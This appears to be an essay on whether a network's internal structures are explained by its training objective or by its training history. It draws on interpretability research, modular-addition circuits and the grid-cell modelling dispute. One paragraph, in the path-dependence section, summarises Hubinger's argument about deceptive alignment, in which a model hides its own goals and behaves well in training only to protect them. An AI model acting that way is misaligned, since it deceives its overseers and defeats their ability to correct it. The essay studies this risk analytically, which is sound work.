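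Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models train, thinks that researchers pay far too little attention to training history. In her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), she compares people who study only finished networks to naturalists before Darwin. Europeans once thought that a small bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being a generous host. Only the evolutionary history shows that the cuckoo is a parasite and the bird its victim. Saphra argues that explanations of a network's parts can likewise fit what we see but be wrong about why those parts are there.

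A structure may have been useful early in training and do nothing now, or it may be a side effect of something else, like a spandrel. Even if a neuron responds only to dogs, for example, the network may not use it to recognize them. Saphra would ask when the neuron appeared, and whether the network's ability to recognize dogs appeared at the same time.

The best reply to Saphra is that we can often find out what a part does without knowing where it came from. We can switch the dog neuron off and see whether the network still recognizes dogs. William Harvey worked out that the heart pumps blood more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. This answers Saphra on how the network works, but not on why it has that neuron. If the neuron turns out to do nothing, its present usefulness can't explain why it is there, and its history is the obvious place to look.

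Watching a network train can also mislead researchers about causes. A structure that appears just before an ability may have produced it, or both may depend on something else. In the second case, the structure would be like the hundredth draw from Pólya's urn, which is good evidence of the outcome but hardly affects it. To learn whether the dog neuron mattered, researchers would have to stop it from forming and see whether the ability still developed. If they trained the network a hundred times and found the same circuit each time, despite different histories, describing one of those histories would add little to an explanation of why such networks have the circuit.

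Saphra's advice is still good, because only comparing the histories can show whether they lead to the same result. Following it doesn't require tracking every training step. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of deep learning should be about the training process, but they want it to predict broad statistics of that process, as physics does for gases, rather than the movement of each weight.

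### Forecasting what training will produce

The same question matters in practice to people who want to predict how future AI systems will behave. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger (2022) define path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, training the same design on the same data can produce quite different models, depending on what each happened to learn first, whereas similar training runs end with essentially the same solution if it is low. This definition is broader than the strict one used for the urn because it also covers the random initial weights.

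If path dependence is low, a forecaster can ignore the order of events and ask which solution training favours overall, perhaps because it is the simplest one that scores well. If path dependence is high, she has to ask what the model will learn first and whether further training would move it away from that.

Hubinger used the distinction in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He worried about a model that has goals of its own and behaves well in training only because it has worked out that doing so will protect them. If path dependence is low, the risk depends on whether such a model is simpler than one with the intended goal. If it is high, much depends on whether the model comes to understand its training before or after its goals settle. Hubinger thought the danger was serious in both cases, but for different reasons, so evidence against one argument may not weaken the other.

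The degree of path dependence in these experiments depends on which outcome is being predicted. Mutlu's pairs had nearly the same accuracy but got different images wrong, so path dependence was low for accuracy and high for the specific errors. McCoy, Min and Linzen found something similar when they trained a hundred copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test sentences, but they hadn't all learned the same thing. On sentences designed to expose a shortcut, such as ones that swap who visited whom, some copies failed every time and others were usually right.

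## When deriving a circuit from the loss explains it

The hundred copies of BERT were trained on the same objective, so the objective can't explain why some of them fell for the shortcut and others didn't. It may still explain what the copies had in common. For an objective to explain a structure inside a network, four things have to be true:

1. The objective and the architecture imply that the best networks contain the structure.
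2. Training reliably brings networks close to the best.
3. The trained network really contains the structure and uses it.
4. A different objective would have produced a different structure, but a different route would not.

If all four hold, the network has the structure because the objective favours it, and we can ignore how this particular network got there.

### How the argument can fail

| What goes wrong | What turns out to be false | Example |
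|---|---|---|
| Different structures do equally well | The best networks contain the structure | The two networks that detect whether exactly one switch is on |
| Training settles away from the optimum | Training comes close to the best | AdamW and the simplex |
| Researchers can find the structure, but it does nothing | The network uses the structure | A dog neuron that plays no part in recognizing dogs |
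| The structure appears whatever the network learns | A different objective would change it | The flat pieces of a ReLU network's function |
| Early training leaves a lasting mark | A different route would not change it | Mutlu's reversed digit groups |

Because of its architecture, a network of ReLU neurons always computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. One could derive the flat pieces for a network trained to recognize cats and then find them in every such network, but the objective wouldn't explain them, since training on dogs would have given the same result.

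The requirement about changing the objective also deals with the problem of the stick and the shadow. Someone who knows a network's circuit can sometimes work out what task the network learned. But editing the circuit after training doesn't change the training data, so the circuit doesn't explain the task.

Even if training reliably comes close to the optimum, we can conclude that the route doesn't matter only if "reliably" covers every route we might ask about, including ones in which a network learns half of its task first.

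### A circuit that passes and one that doesn't

The waves in modular addition come closest to being explained by a derivation from the loss. Morwani and colleagues derived the fact to be explained, that each neuron has a single frequency, and also found it in trained networks.

They also worked out what happens when the task changes. In one alternative, called sparse parity, the input is a list of numbers that are each 1 or −1, and the network has to find the product of a few of them. With two relevant numbers, x and y, two squaring neurons are enough:

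(x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy

Replacing x with 2x and y with y/2 gives the same output, but raises the sum of each neuron's squared input weights from 2 to 4.25. Morwani and colleagues proved that in the best networks all the relevant numbers get weights of equal size. They also showed that a different objective leads to a different structure. For other ways of combining two things, such as performing one reordering of a set of objects after another, they derived features that reflect the symmetries of each operation. Other researchers had already found such features in trained networks.

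The evidence about training routes is weaker, because it comes mainly from networks with different random starting weights. These weights affect which frequency a neuron gets but not whether it ends up with only one. A harder test would be to train a network on one half of the addition table before the other.

The loss doesn't explain the copying circuit that Singh and colleagues found, because the network can lower its loss further by relying on stored labels. Someone who examined the network only halfway through training, when the circuit is working, might think the loss explained it.

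### Predicting a circuit and explaining it

We can predict a circuit without being able to explain it. If 99 networks contain the same circuit, we can confidently predict that the next one will too, but the first 99 don't explain why the hundredth has it. Even a successful derivation from the loss may only predict the circuit if nobody knows whether training would have reached the same structure by other routes.

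An explanation can come after the discovery of what it explains. Papyan and colleagues, for example, observed neural collapse before others derived it. But someone who already knows the answer can adjust the assumptions until the derivation gives it, so those assumptions need independent support.

### What the philosophical accounts would say

The philosophers discussed earlier wrote mostly about biology and physics, but we can apply their accounts to the waves in modular addition. In 2025, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi wrote about mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers trained networks. They define the explanations it seeks as falsifiable accounts of the causal mechanisms actually present in a model.

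| Account | Does the derivation explain why each neuron has one frequency? |
|---|---|
| Sober | Yes, if training gets there from many starting points, though his 1983 view implies that the explanation isn't causal |
| Strevens | Yes, if it comes with a true description, however abstract, of how training gets there |
| Potochnik | Yes, if the causes it cites make the result about as probable as all the causes together do |
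| Rice | Yes, because it shows how the result depends on the trade-off between a wide margin and small weights |
| Batterman and Rice | Only for one design. To explain why different designs share the waves, someone must show why their differences don't matter |
| Kaplan and Craver | It explains how the network adds only by describing the network's real parts |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | The circuit gives a mechanistic explanation of the network's answers, but the margin argument doesn't |

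Some of these disagreements disappear once we specify which question we are asking. Kaplan and Craver ask how the network adds, which we can answer by tracing the numbers through its neurons, without mentioning margins. The margin argument addresses why the network adds in this way rather than another. It also comes closer to satisfying Kaplan and Craver than Parker's model of dung flies does, because it specifies the weights of actual neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition separates mechanistic explanations from other kinds without implying that the others are worthless.

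Sober and Strevens disagree about what counts as describing a cause. They could accept all the same facts about the network, so no experiment would settle their disagreement.

Strevens and Rice disagree more substantially. Suppose thousands of training runs all end near the widest margin, but nobody knows how gradient descent gets there. Rice could say we already have an explanation, because we know what the waves depend on and have good evidence that training reaches the optimum. Strevens would say we are missing the process that produced the waves. Strevens seems right that a gap remains, since the theorem doesn't cover training. For modular addition, He and colleagues have partly filled this gap by showing how one frequency outgrows the others.

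Potochnik's condition is easier to test on networks than on animals. Suppose we train 100 networks and 98 develop the structure. The objective, architecture and optimizer then make the structure about 98 percent probable. Adding each network's exact starting weights and data order would raise the probability to 100 percent for the 98 and lower it to zero for the other two. The explanation without this history works well for the 98, but we need the history to understand the two exceptions.

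### Explaining brains by their objectives

Neuroscientists use the same kind of argument to explain why brains work as they do. Nancy Kanwisher, Meenakshi Khosla and Katharina Dobs defended it in 2023, and proposed training networks on a task that people perform, then checking whether the networks come to share features of human perception. For example, people are unusually bad at recognizing upside-down faces. Networks trained to recognize faces show a similar weakness, while networks trained only to recognize other objects don't. This is evidence that the weakness comes from the task of recognizing faces.

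Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argued that a difficult task leaves few possible solutions, so a brain and a network that both solve it are likely to solve it in similar ways. If they are right, deriving a structure from an objective should work better for harder tasks. But someone still has to show that a particular task is hard enough to rule out other solutions.

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording (2019) pointed out that a short program can train a network with millions of weights and is far easier to understand than those weights. They suggested that the rules by which brains learn and develop may also be simpler than the resulting brains. This is a good reason for studying learning, but not for studying the objective alone, because the program also includes the architecture and the rule for changing the weights.

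Mazviita Chirimuuta (2014) defended efficient coding explanations, which show that a neuron's behaviour transmits information efficiently. If a cell in the eye can produce ten distinguishable responses, it carries the most information about brightness when it uses all ten equally often. Its response should therefore change fastest over the most common levels of brightness. Chirimuuta argued that such an explanation differs from a mechanistic one, since many biological mechanisms can carry out the same computation.

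### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a part of the brain involved in navigation. Each one fires when the animal is at one of many places that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Cells in the same group, called a module, have the same pattern shifted by different amounts, and each module has its own spacing between those places.

This arrangement could help an animal with path integration, which means keeping track of its position by adding up its own movements. In a corridor with 60 positions, an animal with a separate cell for each position would need 60 cells. Three modules of three, four and five cells, each repeating along the corridor, need only 12, because every position has a different combination of active cells. A step forward also moves the activity on by one cell in each module, wherever the animal is. If the cells fired at irregular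 places instead, the animal would have to learn the effect of a step separately for each combination. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) makes this argument for two dimensions.

Several groups trained recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at each time step, to path integrate. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues reported in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that such networks develop hexagonal grid cells if their neurons' activity can't be negative. That seemed to explain why brains have grid cells.

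Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), tested this claim on more than 11,000 networks. Each network received a starting position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide, followed by a series of velocities, and was trained to output the resulting position. Most learned to do this to within 10 centimetres, but few had even one neuron with a grid-like pattern.

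Whether grids developed depended on how the network had to report its position. Networks trained to give coordinates didn't develop grids, and neither did networks whose output units each had to respond most strongly at one spot and more weakly further away. Grids appeared only when each output unit also had to be suppressed in a ring around its spot, and only for some versions of that target.

The ring matters because it can favour a particular spacing. In a one-dimensional model with excitation of strength α_E and width σ_E, and inhibition of strength α_I and width σ_I, the favoured spacing is 2π/k, where

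k² = 2 ln(α_I σ_I³ / (α_E σ_E³)) / (σ_I² − σ_E²)

With widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, the spacing is about 78 centimetres if the excitation is twice as strong as the inhibition, and about 111 centimetres if it is four times as strong. If it is eight times as strong or more, the model doesn't favour any particular spacing. The researchers' choice of target also set the grid spacing in the trained networks, so the spacing wasn't a prediction about the brain.

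The starting weights also sometimes mattered. Schaeffer and colleagues trained 1,086 networks on related targets, mostly ones for which the theory allowed grids. Only one did as well as networks trained on the original target, and two others with the same settings as that one but different random seeds did poorly.

So path integration doesn't by itself imply grid cells, and changing the output target changes the result even when the task stays the same. Path integration doesn't seem to be one of the tasks that leave few solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues add that even a perfect match wouldn't reveal the brain's objective, because different objectives can have the same best solution.

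These networks also illustrate the difference between predicting neural activity and explaining it. Other researchers had found that the networks' activity predicted activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as another mouse's activity did, even though the networks contained few grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that a good statistical fit is easier to get when a network's activity varies in more independent ways. They note that such networks did predict the mouse data better, but caution that this is not yet strong evidence.

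Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that grid cells appear exactly when their earlier theory predicts. This reasonably defends a theory that includes the output target, but not the simpler claim that path integration and nonnegative activity are enough to produce grid cells.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that the theory is about patterns in the targets. Networks with no information about velocity can also develop grids when trained on those targets. They also disputed the theory's accuracy. They said the reply had shown that grids were robust only for target widths between 11 and 13 centimetres. When they tried widths from 8 to 20 centimetres in networks of the same size, the grids were again highly sensitive to the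 width.

The special targets explain why these networks have hexagonal grids rather than no pattern, but path integration does seem to explain why the grids are aligned. Dorrell and Whittington point out that without path integration, the targets produce grids whose orientations fall into two groups 30 degrees apart. When the networks also have to path integrate, their grids line up, as those of real grid cells in a module do.

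Dorrell and Whittington also favour a different objective, from their own earlier work. Let g(x) be the list of all the neurons' activities at position x. They require a fixed set of weights W for each movement d, such that

g(x + d) = W(d)g(x)

wherever the animal starts. The neurons' activity must also be nonnegative and limited in total, and different positions must be easy to tell apart. The best code then depends on whether the objective keeps rewarding the separation of positions that are already easy to distinguish. In their version, the penalty for confusing two positions is exp(−r²/2), where r is the difference between their codes in suitable units. Raising r from 0 to 1 lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.61, but raising it from 3 to 4 lowers it only from 0.011 to 0.0003.

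| Objective, with few neurons | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rewarding extra separation | Cells that each fire at one place | One module of grid cells |
| Almost stops rewarding it | Cells that each fire at several scattered places | Several modules of grid cells |

This is a much better explanation than the original, because it shows which changes to the objective would change the code. It also depends on neurons being scarce, because with plenty of them the best code in all four cases uses cells that each fire at one place.

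Dorrell and Whittington think that the field has largely settled on this kind of theory, but that some of the evidence is thin. They know of only two models in which several modules emerge as the best solution, and both use the objective they proposed. In ordinary recurrent networks, neurons with striped patterns seem to do the path integration, and the networks can manage without their grid cells, even though path integration was supposed to explain those cells. Brains also have cells that respond to both grid position and direction, and no model trained on an objective has yet reproduced the way these cells seem to update the brain's estimate of the animal's position.

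A reviewer of Dorrell and Whittington's paper objected that one can't safely work out what grid cells are for while also adjusting a model until grid cells appear. They replied that a theory that works only for certain parameter values may simply be true for those values. They also conceded that they had overstated the experimental evidence linking grid cells to path integration.

Their point about parameters is correct, but the values need independent evidence. Parker had measured the search and guarding time he used in his model of dung flies. The output units were supposed to represent the brain's place cells, but nobody has found the ring of suppression in those cells. We also can't rerun the evolution of the entorhinal cortex, so it is much harder to show that brains would have reached the best code by other routes.

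### What would prove that the details don't matter

Given a collection of networks that turned out alike, Batterman and Rice would still want to know why the differences between the networks had no effect. Simon and colleagues think a mathematical theory of deep learning is emerging, and they review several results that bear on this.

Some of these results show that a detail doesn't matter, but not why. For example, image generators with different designs can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. This is strong evidence that the design has little effect on those pictures, but it doesn't explain why.

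In simpler cases there is a proof. Suppose a layer's weights are random and never change. The similarity between its responses to two images is then an average over its neurons. The random error in that average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n neurons, so a hundred times as many neurons makes the error ten times smaller. As with the telephone waits, the calculation shows that the random details disappear and why.

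But that layer hasn't learned anything, and the same limitation affects some of the best-understood results about very wide networks. If the starting weights shrink with width at the usual rate, an infinitely wide network learns while its internal representations barely change. Theorists can calculate what the network will compute, but training doesn't build new circuits in it.

Scaling down the output makes such networks learn new internal features. In an experiment by Simon and colleagues, a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons turned towards the directions used by the three neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, its weights hardly moved, even though the loss fell. A theory of circuits therefore has to take this scale into account.

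We could also prove that a detail is irrelevant by showing that training erases it. But gradient flow preserves some properties of the starting weights, such as the difference between the squared weights in the two-weight network. Simon and colleagues describe similar conserved quantities in larger networks, including in the attention layers of transformers. Training on random samples gradually changes these quantities in ways theorists can predict. These quantities are a good place to look for traces of a network's history.

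Many theorists hope to ignore a network's exact size by treating the network as an approximation to an infinite one, much as biologists treat a large population as infinite. Simon and colleagues call this idea the Discretization Hypothesis and say nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. It would be false if being finite gave networks a general benefit they couldn't get any other way.

A proof about circuits would also need an exact definition of a circuit and a way to tell when two networks have the same circuit. Simon and colleagues list how to define features and circuits, and how to measure whether two networks represent things alike, as open problems.

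Another of their open questions is whether training favours the simplest function with a low loss, in some precise sense of "simplest". A positive answer would greatly help attempts to derive what networks learn, because we would know which of the many good solutions training selects. But two circuits can compute the same function, so we might still not know which circuit a network has.

In the two-weight network with a penalty, we know that the effect of the starting weights disappears, why it disappears, and how long that takes. A proof for a circuit in a large model would have to show the same things about the effects of the starting weights and the order of the data.
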